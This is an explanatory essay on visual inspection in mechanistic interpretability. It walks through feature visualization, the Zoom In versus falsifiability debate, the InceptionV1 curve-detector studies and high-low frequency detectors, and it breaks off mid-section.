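# Visual inspection as a route to mechanistic discoveries in neural networks

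## What the pictures show and what counts as a discovery

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of constants, called weights, which are set by training rather than by a programmer. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but nobody writes down how the resulting calculation works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. A trained network has too many weights to read one by one, so researchers often draw some part of it and look at the drawing. Several of the field's best-known findings began this way. Because these pictures are easy to make and easy to read too much into, it matters in each case what the picture contributed beyond an idea to test, and which evidence then confirmed the idea.

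### The parts of a network

A neuron, or unit, takes the outputs of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 yield 0.666. That output is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer is a set of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel, and a deep network is a stack of layers.

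Networks that process images mostly use convolution. A convolutional neuron applies one small grid of weights, such as five by five, at every position of the image. This produces one number per position, and together these numbers form a map of where the neuron responds. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, but the wider sense of "neuron" is more convenient for reading the work on vision. Much of that work is about InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier that Google trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet.

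Current language models have a different design, the transformer. It works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each position in the sequence carries a vector, a list of hundreds or even tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Some layers consist of ordinary neurons, which treat each position separately. Others consist of attention heads, which move information between positions. If xⱼ is the vector at position j, a head adds to position i the quantity

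hᵢ = M Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ

The table of numbers Aᵢⱼ is the attention pattern, which shows how much position i draws on each position j it can attend to. The matrix M determines what the head copies and the form in which it arrives. The head uses one set of weights to compute A anew for each text, while M comes from another set and is fixed after training.

### Six kinds of picture

Feature visualization produces an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. In symbols, it looks for

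x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) measures how unnatural the image is, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the score, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 such steps for most of their images. The idea goes back to Dumitru Erhan's work of 2009, which merely held the overall size of the input fixed.

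Without the penalty, the image fills with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the neuron but does not appear in photographs. One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, though this also suppresses genuine edges. Another shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to such changes survive. A third searches only among images that a separate generative network can produce. This gives the most lifelike results, but as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge, it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the generator.

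A feature visualization shows what activates a neuron most strongly and leaves out nearly everything that activates it less. For example, one neuron's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the optimiser had to produce several images that differed from one another, the eyes disappeared from some of them but the fur remained. The real photographs that activated the neuron included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

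Photographs like that one are dataset examples. To get them, a researcher runs the network over a large collection of real inputs, records the neuron's activation for each, and displays the ones with the highest values in a grid. The great advantage of this method is that every image is real. But a photograph contains many things at once and the activation is a single number, so the grid doesn't show which of those things mattered. *Curve Detectors* reports that many of the strongest examples for one curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 are pictures of clocks. The grid also omits the weaker activations, which are the great majority for most neurons. Sampling from the whole range includes them, but the researcher then has many more images to look at.

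A weight plot shows a connection between neurons rather than a response. In a convolutional network, the weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, and the plot colours each cell by sign and size. Activity of the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. Readers can interpret the grid only if they already know what the two neurons respond to. The grid also omits the later neuron's other inputs and sometimes part of the computation between the two neurons. For example, many connections in InceptionV1 run through a narrow intermediate layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) multiplies the two sets of weights together to get a single grid, and notes that this ignores one ReLU.

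An attention plot draws the table A for a particular text, as a shaded grid or as lines between words. It omits M, so it shows where a head takes information from but not which information it takes. A thick line to a word also need not mean that the word itself mattered, because by the middle of a transformer the vector at position j contains material that earlier heads brought there from other positions. Elhage and colleagues find that taking such plots at face value is sound when heads act in isolation but can mislead when one head builds on another's output.

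The remaining two kinds of picture start from whole vectors of activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from these vectors, such as whether a passage is in German. If the property has a spatial layout, like the contents of each square on a game board, the researcher can probe for each square and use the results to colour in a map of the board. The map includes only what the researcher thought to label, and it doesn't show whether later layers use the information that the probes recover.

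A two-dimensional projection turns each vector into a dot on a page. Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the two perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the others. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives a good example of how far intuition can go wrong here. Points drawn from a bell curve are densest in the middle, in one dimension or two. In a thousand dimensions, nearly all the points from the same distribution lie in a thin shell about 31.6 units (the square root of 1,000) from the centre. When these points are projected onto a page, they are again densest in the middle, so the plot doesn't show that the region around the original centre is almost empty.

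### Four claims and their tests

Someone who sees a picture full of dog fur will probably say that the neuron "detects fur". That could mean any of four things:

1. Response: the component responds to X.
2. Selectivity: it responds to X and to little else.
3. Mechanism: it computes X from its inputs in a stated way.
4. Use: the network uses it for a stated purpose.

*Curve Detectors* similarly distinguishes three questions: whether a neuron detects curves or something correlated with them, whether it detects many kinds of curve, and whether it has a second function.

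To test a claim that a unit responds to X, researchers need to change X while holding everything else constant. Feature visualization does this in part, because the optimiser keeps only what raises the activation, and Olah and colleagues count it as causal evidence for that reason. Dataset examples alone do not, because other properties can vary along with X. In a cleaner test, the researcher draws a series of synthetic inputs in which only one property varies, such as orientation, and plots the activation against that property. If this tuning curve is flat or peaks in the wrong place, the claim is false.

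Selectivity is harder to establish, because the researcher has to look for counterexamples. This requires sampling inputs across the whole range of activations, including weak ones, and ideally labelling them without knowing which activation each produced. Some neurons are far from selective. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make weights harder to interpret as well as neurons harder to label. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single set of weights stands for 25 possible relations. Sparse autoencoders are meant to address this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning. An October 2023 article in Anthropic's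 *Transformer Circuits Thread* reported using one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. No finite search can rule out a rare second meaning in any component, so selectivity is always a matter of degree.

A claim about a mechanism is a claim about the weights in a circuit, the field's term for a set of components and the weights between them. The researcher has to state the algorithm the circuit carries out and predict what will happen when someone edits particular weights. A more demanding test is to set the weights by hand according to that algorithm and check whether the result behaves like the trained neuron. A good-looking weight plot is a reason to try this test, but it can't replace the test because of what the plot leaves out.

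To show that the network uses a component, the researcher has to intervene in the running network and watch the output. Ablation removes or neutralises a component. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which zeroing a single "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent, and an image generator that drew less than half as many tree pixels after researchers zeroed twenty "tree" units. In an activation intervention, the researcher sets internal activations to chosen values and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Switching on the same generator's "door" units made it add doors to a building, but not to the sky. The effect of those units therefore depends on the surrounding image content, which a label like "door neuron" does not convey.

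The results of interventions can also be ambiguous. If ablating a component changes nothing, the component may be idle, or other components may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos point to a text model with a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Other researchers removed it and found that the model still detected sentiment about as well as before. The neuron responds to sentiment, but the evidence that the model uses it is weak. Meta AI (2020) compares neurons of this sort to a car's exhaust, which varies with the car's speed without propelling it. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron may respond to many unrelated features and still be essential to the model, so evidence for one of the four claims does not establish the next.

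### The microscope and the demand for falsifiable hypotheses

*Zoom In* makes the most ambitious case for trusting visual inspection. Olah and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argue that sciences have often begun when an instrument let people see their subject in finer detail. Their main example is the microscope, which by their account languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was qualitative, but it still led to cell biology. Olah and colleagues propose to study networks in the same spirit, one neuron and one weight at a time.

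The essay makes three deliberately speculative claims. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, meaning directions in a layer's activations, which are often just single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The essay models these on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which are still accepted and one of which, the third, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for their own third claim is anecdotal, consisting of a couple of simple visual features that recur across several image classifiers.

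They support their reading of the pictures with other evidence. For curve-detecting neurons, they list seven kinds of argument, beginning with an optimised image and ending with a hand-built circuit, and they offer the list as a general toolkit. Most of the arguments concern what the neurons respond to, how selectively they respond, or how they work. The "feature use" argument shows that later neurons which plausibly need curves do draw on the curve detectors, but it does not show that the network's final answers depend on them.

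One weakness of the comparison with the microscope is that nobody has an independent view of what a neuron responds to, whereas a microscopist can check a drawing of a hair or a pin against the object itself. Researchers developing feature visualization also chose their penalties partly because the images came out better.

Leavitt and Morcos, writing from Facebook AI Research in the same year, raise this concern. They argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it, and that inspecting pictures by eye invites cherry-picking and can lead researchers to see what they expect. They regard intuition as a necessary first step, but they also want a hypothesis specific enough to be proved false, along with measurements, baselines and, where a method is supposed to help people, experiments on people.

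They illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in stages. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function is untestable, since nobody can say what would count against it. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because their existence is little evidence about function. A better prediction is that removing them lowers accuracy. In the strong version, removing the neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, lowers accuracy on images containing that feature, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing those combinations should do more damage than removing single neurons.

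Both papers call for falsifiable claims, so they disagree less than it first appears. They differ partly over neurons. Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks under a penalty on class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron's response differs between categories of image, and the networks worked about as well without that selectivity, sometimes better. They conclude that selective neurons may be a red herring. This seems too strong, because the experiment shows that a network can do without such neurons, not whether an ordinary network uses the ones it has.

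Careful testing doesn't help until there is a good hypothesis to test. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note from March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that a nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and no test of the listed candidates would have helped. Numbers can also mislead. In one of their team's own projects, the summary statistics looked promising until someone inspected the features. Olah and Jermyn propose trusting a picture when its structure is too intricate to be noise and cannot have come from the measuring method or the input. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, don't meet this standard because most of their structure comes from the image itself.

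That is a sensible filter, but a picture can pass it before anyone knows what the structure is. Passing it shows that there is something to explain, which is a weaker claim than even a response claim. Leavitt and Morcos's demands still apply to the other claims, and the field has only partly met them. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic studies come closer to meeting these demands than other interpretability work does, and their hypotheses range from weakly to moderately falsifiable.

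## Curve detectors: from optimised images to a hand-built copy

In mid-2018 Chris Olah noticed a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that responded to the same kind of curve, each at a different orientation. The contribution notes he and his colleagues at OpenAI published two years later credit him with this observation and early versions of several tests. Nick Cammarata did much of the detailed work that followed. Hints of curve detectors go back at least to figures that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2013. Noticing the family was more useful than noticing another curve detector because it leads to a prediction. If someone rotates an image that activates one of the neurons, that neuron should gradually stop responding and the one tuned to the next orientation should start.

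The team chose curves as a test case in a dispute about whether neurons detect meaningful things. Most researchers accept that the first layers of a vision network contain edge detectors, but many doubt reports of neurons that detect ears or cars, since these neurons might only respond to a texture that tends to accompany those features. Curves lie between these extremes. They are easy to draw, nobody had trained InceptionV1 to find them, and their detectors are few enough layers from the pixels for researchers to follow every connection back to the input.

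InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers. The family described here consists of ten neurons in the third of these layers, 3b. The feature visualization for each neuron shows arcs that face one way. The two sides of an arc usually have bright, opposite colours, which suggests that the neuron responds more strongly when the colour changes at the boundary. Short lines also stick out from the arc at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Even when the optimiser had to produce several dissimilar images for the same neuron, every image contained curves.

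These neurons are therefore unlikely to be polysemantic in the usual sense. But a neuron could respond most strongly to a perfect arc and still respond weakly to something else nearly all the time, and optimised images would not reveal this.

### Seven tests on one neuron

Most of the tests concern a single neuron, number 379 in layer 3b (3b:379), because some of them required a lot of manual labour. The researchers first measured how often it responds, using its values before the ReLU, which also show how close it comes to responding when its output is zero. Across ImageNet, these values average about −200 and are positive in only 11 per cent of cases. Within that 11 per cent, the number of cases falls exponentially as the activation rises. These figures rule out a neuron that responds to nearly everything, but they are no evidence that it detects curves in particular, since many other things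 are also uncommon in photographs.

The researchers then sampled images from the whole range of activations and laid them out in order, in what they called a quilt. The images with the strongest activations contain curves much like those in the feature visualization. Images with weakly positive activations contain imperfect curves, which are too flat or slightly off-orientation. Images near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, and those at the negative end contain curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred orientation. So weaker activations do not correspond to a different subject, at least not in any way that is obvious in a random sample.

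The quilt still leaves the problem of the clocks among the strongest examples: perhaps 3b:379 detects clocks and the curves are incidental. To find out, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. Before the ReLU, the neuron's sum is

s = b + Σₖ wₖaₖ

where aₖ is the activation of an earlier neuron at some position, wₖ is the weight on it, and b is a constant. Each product wₖaₖ is exactly what that input contributed. Attribution is often controversial in deep networks, but over a single layer the sum is linear and the division is uncontroversial. The team took the absolute values of these products, so as to include whatever held the neuron back, and ran feature visualization on the resulting combination of earlier neurons. The output is a grey drawing, laid over the photograph, of what affected 3b:379. The drawings contain the curves in the photographs,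 which counts against the clock explanation.

This evidence is good, though slightly circular. The earlier neurons that feed 3b:379 are mostly line detectors and cruder curve detectors, so a drawing made from their contributions will tend to consist of lines and curves. The drawing shows that the neuron got its signal from curve-like parts of the picture, provided the team has interpreted the earlier neurons correctly.

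Someone who looks through images already sorted by activation might also find the pattern he expects, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 images without seeing their activations. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. He sorted them into curves with the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. When the team compared his labels with the activations, the groups separated cleanly, and the strongest activations belonged to images he had labelled as curves.

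However, many images that activated the neuron had been labelled "unrelated". Attribution drawings showed faint curves in many of them, and Cammarata reported that after hundreds of curves he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a subtle curve was real. The team concluded that 3b:379 was, in these cases, a "superhuman curve detector". That may be right, but the team settled disagreements between the blind labels and the hypothesis in favour of the hypothesis, using drawings that tend to contain curves. A fairer check would have been for a second labeller to look specifically for faint curves in both active and inactive images.

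Next, the researchers took photographs that activated one of the ten neurons, rotated them, and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's activation rises and falls in a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one bump ends the next begins, as expected if the neurons form a family. Texture or subject matter would not easily explain this pattern, because rotating a photograph changes neither.

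Photographs do not come with labels for the radius or orientation of their curves, so the team also drew curves for which it knew both. Testing with drawn stimuli is standard in visual neuroscience, and the experiment's design follows earlier work on curve-detecting neurons in the brain. Neuroscientists who examined single units in a convolutional network in the same way also found many that respond to the curvature of boundaries almost as selectively as some neurons in V4, an area of the primate visual cortex.

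The team drew curves, varying their orientation and curvature independently, and plotted the activation of 3b:379 as a heat map. The best drawings had roughly the orientation and curvature seen in its feature visualization, and raised its activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. A bare arc on a plain background was enough, so a strong response doesn't require a clock, wheel or fur. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference.

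The map is triangular because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. A straight line has only one direction, but a tight curve turns through many within the neuron's field of view, and a complete circle contains all of them.

The tests with drawn curves did not rule out that the neuron might respond to any shape with a contour running in the right direction. It tolerates a wide range of radii and responds partially even to straight edges, which are in effect curves of infinite radius. The researchers could not draw every possible shape, so they tested angles. When they varied the orientation and sharpness of a drawn angle, the map of activations showed two lines, one for each side of the angle lying along the tangent of the preferred curve. The activation was strongest where the two lines met, which is where the angle looks most like the curve. As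 the researchers rounded the corner in steps, the maximum activation rose at each step and the space between the lines filled in. The neuron therefore responds to pieces of contour, but it responds more strongly the better they fit together into an arc.

These tests do not always give such a clear answer, and drawn curves alone would have led to the wrong label for neuron 406 in the next layer, 4a. It looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. The team concluded that it was better to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

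### Counting cases or weighing them

For the blind labelling, the team had deliberately sampled strong activations far more often than they occur. Once the team corrected for this, strong activations were too rare to see on the graph. The neuron is silent most of the time, and when it responds, it usually does so weakly, often to images that Cammarata had labelled "unrelated". A sceptic could argue that a neuron that responds mostly to unrelated images is not really a curve detector.

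The team's answer was to weight each case by the size of the activation. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a neuron sees 1,000 images:

| Type of image | Number | Activation of each | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various, neuron silent | 890 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated, weak response | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Curves, strong response | 10 | 120 | 1,200 |

Curves make up 1 per cent of all the images and about 9 per cent of those that activate the neuron. But they supply 1,200 of the 2,200 units of activation, or about 55 per cent. In general, if p(a) is the probability of activation a, and q(a) is the share of images at that activation that contain curves, then the contribution of curves to the expected value is

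Σ a p(a) q(a) / Σ a p(a)

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55 per cent.

This measure is preferable to a plain count because later neurons multiply the activation by a weight, so an activation of 120 affects them twelve times as much as an activation of 10. It may still understate the importance of strong responses, because some layers of InceptionV1 pass on only the highest value in each neighbourhood.

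The team attributes the remaining 45 per cent to labelling errors and to noisy images that set the neuron off by mistake. The faint curves in the attribution drawings give this some support, but the 55 per cent figure is also compatible with a neuron a good part of whose activity has other causes. It is better evidence that curves are the main cause of the neuron's activity than that they are the only one.

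The same imbalance explains why the team did not report what share of all curves the neuron detects. In the example above, the neuron is silent on 890 images. If the labeller wrongly marks 2 per cent of them as curves, he adds about 18 false curves to the ten real ones. The neuron would then appear to miss most curves, even though it had detected every real one.

### How the weights build a curve

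To explain how the weights produce these responses, *Zoom In* concentrates on the connection between the early curve detectors in layer 3a and the full ones in 3b. For two neurons with the same preferred orientation, the weights form a five-by-five grid in which the positive values lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative values and zeros. At each point along its arc, the 3b neuron is excited by the 3a neuron that detects a short curve tangent to the arc there. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points and therefore suppress the 3b neuron. If an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the 3b neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that better matches the early detector.

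Earlier layers work similarly, combining edge filters into crude lines, then into proper lines and early curves, both of which feed the curve detectors in 3b. The early curve detectors make a characteristic error, responding weakly to curves 180 degrees from their preferred orientation. The team calls these responses echoes, and they are gone by 3b. The negative weights from opposing orientations would help to remove them.

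Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe a regularity that makes this circuit much easier to understand. When both neurons are replaced with versions rotated by the same angle, the grid of weights between them rotates too. If θ and φ are the preferred orientations of the earlier and later neuron, r is any rotation, and W(p) is the weight at position p in the grid, then approximately

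W from θ+r to φ+r, at the rotated position = W from θ to φ, at p

so the pattern depends on the difference between the two orientations and hardly at all on the orientations themselves. With ten evenly spaced orientations in each layer there would be 100 grids but only ten patterns to learn. The real spacing is less even than that, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the four curve detectors in their main illustration for their clean weights.

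They also used this regularity to make a prediction. They built a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1, forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies, and trained it on ImageNet. By their own description, its accuracy was abysmal, because they had not tuned it. But it learned curve detectors in the same layer as InceptionV1, and several other families known from that network. They regard this as a successful prediction and as some protection against fooling themselves. It was a real prediction that the network would learn to detect curves, whereas the design guaranteed the rotation. Judging whether two features are "analogous" still involves looking at pictures of them, however.

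### The hand-built copy

The strongest test was to build the circuit from scratch. In software, a programmer making a clean-room copy works from a description of what a program does and never sees its code. Olah (2020) presents a clean-room copy of the curve detectors in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a talk at a computer vision conference, under the question "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" He wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending with curve detectors. He chose the copy's roughly 50,000 weights without training the network or consulting the original's values.

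Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the hand-built network with InceptionV1 by showing both the same drawn curves. The hand-built neurons approximate InceptionV1's over a range of radii and orientations. InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond in much the same way whatever the colour or texture of a curve, but the hand-built ones do not. Other neurons in InceptionV1's early layers contribute to that tolerance, and the copy reproduces only the part of the circuit that deals with shape.

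The hand-built copy tests whether the proposed algorithm is sufficient, which pictures of the neurons' responses could not do. Dataset examples, tuning curves and heat maps describe only inputs and outputs, and many different calculations could produce the same results. A person can also look at a weight plot, tell a plausible story about tangent curves, and be wrong without noticing, because smaller connections left out of the story might be essential. The artificial neurons, built to combine lines and short curves along a tangent, responded to the drawn curves with the right preferences, so the algorithm is sufficient for this behaviour.

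The weight plots are the main evidence on the separate question of whether InceptionV1 uses that algorithm and nothing else. They show that the large weights lie where the algorithm requires. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second mechanism, but they acknowledge that they do not understand the role of many small weights. The copy's trouble with colour and texture confirms that the original contains more than the simple account describes.

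The copy was also not entirely a "clean room" reimplementation, because Olah had worked out the algorithm by studying InceptionV1 and knew roughly what the weights looked like before he wrote the program. The result still wasn't an accident, since 50,000 weights are too many to reproduce from memory. In a stricter version, someone who had never seen the original would build the copy from the written description.

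The copy is also not evidence that the curve detectors matter to InceptionV1's final answers. Testing that would require intervening in the original network. Olah gives an example from another circuit, in which removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Fragility, combing and the cost of the work

The heat maps that support the curve hypothesis also show that the detectors are fragile. The maps contain many thin wisps, where a barely visible change in a drawing's orientation or curvature moves the activation by several standard deviations. The maps vary only those two properties, and the researchers expect that a search over all of an image's thousands of pixels would find worse cases. So "3b:379 detects curves" accurately describes the neuron's usual behaviour but does not predict its activation for every curve. The team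 found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the network's second layer.

Combing, the weak response to short lines at right angles to the curve, remains unexplained. It appears in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on a dataset of places instead of ImageNet. There is also a hint of it in a macaque. Researchers used something like feature visualization on a neuron in the monkey's visual cortex and found that one of its strongest stimuli was a circle with lines sticking out. The team lists several possible reasons for combing, none clearly more likely than the others. Many real curves have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock face. Curve detectors might help to detect fur. Perpendicular lines might provide contrast with the curve. Or combing might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a detector, with no use of its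 own.

When the team tried using the neurons to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted lines running out from the edges, and the researchers did not claim to beat conventional methods. But combing also shows the value of optimised images. Nobody had predicted it, and anyone who looked closely could see it in the first images. A researcher who only measured responses to smooth drawn arcs would have had no reason to look for it.

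Another weakness is that one person, an author of the hypothesis, labelled all the images. He also concentrated on a single neuron, 3b:379. The rotation and drawing experiments cover the rest of the family, so it would be surprising if this neuron were an exception, but the 55 per cent figure applies only to it.

The team expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and in 2020 Olah reported that his team understood about 3,000 of them quite well. Most of those had clearly not been studied as closely. The team argues that a glance is usually enough to learn the basics, and that it had understood the basics of the curve family at first sight.

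Months of testing confirmed the first impression of the curve detectors and added detail, such as how they respond to angles. But little can be generalised from this case, because the team chose curve detectors for being a modest step beyond what everyone accepted, easy to draw and close to the input. Estimating how often first impressions are right would require a random sample of neurons, including those that looked obvious and turned out to be something else.

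### The missing orientations

The curve detectors leave some gaps in their coverage of orientations, although Olah and colleagues wrote that together they cover the full 360 degrees. Cammarata later devised the radial tuning curve, which plots each neuron's activation around a circle according to the orientation of the curve it is shown. This revealed two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Another group of neurons in the same layer, called double curve detectors, partly explain the gaps and help to fill them. Each responds to curves at two quite different orientations, so they fit awkwardly into a family whose members are supposed to detect one thing each.

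Liv Gorton, a researcher at Cellware Labs, suspected that the double curve detectors were a sign of superposition. This is the idea that a network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons. A feature stored in this way has no neuron of its own, so a search through the neurons one by one will miss it, however good the pictures are. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. These approximate a layer's activation vector x as

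x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction, each fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature for the given image, and b is a constant. Training penalises large values of fᵢ(x) to keep the features sparse. A single neuron can be one of these directions, but so can a mixture of many.

Gorton trained the autoencoders on ImageNet activations from five early layers of the network and tested the resulting features with the earlier team's drawn curves and radial plots. Some of the features in 3b closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding to curves at orientations where no neuron did. Testing with drawn curves matters because sparse autoencoder features can look convincing in a grid of photographs. Earlier work had made a specific prediction about the missing orientations, and the drawn curves could have refuted it.

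The result for the double curve detector 3b:359 is harder to interpret. Its activity split mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve, and another double curve. Gorton thought the double curve feature might be a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty. As the penalty rose, the double curve's maximum activation shrank and those of the two single curves grew. This fits the superposition explanation, but it also means that what the neuron appears to represent depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses, and a heavy enough penalty might split things that belong together. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers the cases as examples without a systematic defence.

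*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the search to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and reports curve detectors among their features. The test again uses drawn curves of different angles and curvatures. For each angle, it keeps only the feature's highest activation over all patches and curvatures. This is a reasonable way to find a preferred orientation, but the maxima do not show how reliably the feature responds to an ordinary curve at a given angle.

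*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) challenges the idea of a family of separate detectors. As a curve rotates through 360 degrees, the layer's activation vector moves along a closed loop. A neuron, or a feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, is a single direction, so it can respond to only part of that loop. The paper uses a modified autoencoder in which one feature, called a block, can span several dimensions. A single block stays active at every orientation and reconstructs the whole loop. On this view, the ten neurons and Gorton's extra features are fragments of one representation of orientation, and the gaps are orientations that no neuron's direction happened to match.

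The block also contains a second pattern, which completes two cycles while the curve turns once. The basic pattern varies like cos θ and sin θ, and the second like cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The second pattern therefore repeats every 180 degrees. *Structuring Sparsity* uses it to explain why some families of neurons in InceptionV1 do not distinguish an orientation from its opposite. Olah and colleagues had noticed these families in 2020 and attributed the repetition to symmetry in what the neurons detect.

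This account is attractive because it explains several oddities at once. However, the method assumes that features can be low-dimensional spaces, so it is not very surprising that it finds one. It also shows only that a single block can represent the whole loop, not that later layers use the loop as a unit. The weights in InceptionV1 connect individual neurons, and the hand-built copy worked with separate detectors at separate orientations. It may be accurate to describe the detectors both as separate units and as points on one loop, but someone who inspects neurons one at a time sees only the separate units, and it took a different method to suggest the loop.

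## High-low frequency detectors: an unexpected feature

Curve detectors were easy to believe in because neuroscientists already knew of similar neurons in animals. But a researcher who expects curves may see them in an ambiguous picture. A feature nobody expected is a better test of visual inspection, and the team at OpenAI came across one in layer 3a of InceptionV1, just before the layer with the ten curve neurons.

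The feature concerns spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern alternates over a given distance. Stripes that repeat every λ pixels have a frequency of 1/λ, and any image can be written as a sum of such patterns. Gravel, feathers and small print are rich in high frequencies because light and dark alternate every few pixels, while a clear sky or a blurred wall contains mostly low frequencies. Many photographs contain both, since a lens focused on a bird blurs the branches behind it.

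### A find made while sorting neurons

*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families. The work grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. For each neuron, the team looked at a feature visualization, dataset examples and the connections to neighbouring layers. They studied a few neurons in detail and spent only a few minutes on many others. They suspected that some families were real and described many others as categories of convenience.

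During this work, Olah noticed neurons whose optimised images had fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) count fifteen in layer 3a in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, and write that they would not have expected such a feature. They wanted to address the worry that studying circuits might only work for highly intuitive features.

The surprise makes it less likely that the team saw what it was hoping to see, but doesn't rule it out. Once Olah had described the pattern, he and his colleagues could interpret later pictures in light of it, and people sorting a thousand neurons into families tend to find families. The feature is also only slightly beyond intuition, because a short English phrase, "fine on one side, smooth on the other", can describe it. Olah and colleagues found many neurons in layer 3b for which they had no such phrase.

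### Checking the response

The tests resemble those on the curve neurons but took less work. The team used the optimiser to produce several different images for neuron 136 in layer 3a (3a:136). The contrast in frequency appeared in all of them. Other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thought these probably lay outside the area that affects the neuron.

The photographs that activate neuron 3a:136 most strongly often show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. The neuron also responds to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues conclude that these neurons are not simply boundary detectors, because a change in frequency is enough to activate them without an object boundary.

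Schubert then generated test images in which one half had a fine pattern and the other half a coarse one. He varied the orientation of the divide and the ratio between the two frequencies, and plotted each neuron's activation against both. Every neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and the team reports that together these ranges cover the full circle. The team had said the same of the curve neurons, but a closer look later found gaps in their coverage.

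These checks make a good case that the neurons respond to frequency contrast, but a weaker case that they respond selectively to it. The photographs are only the ones that activated the neurons most strongly. For 3b:379, Cammarata labelled a sample from the whole range of activations without knowing the activations, but nobody did this for the high-low frequency detectors. The synthetic images all contained the predicted contrast, so they show how the neurons respond to different versions of it but reveal little about what else might activate them.

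### Two ways to build an oriented detector

A neuron that responds most strongly when fine texture is on the left has an orientation. Schubert and colleagues considered two possible explanations for how the network produces it.

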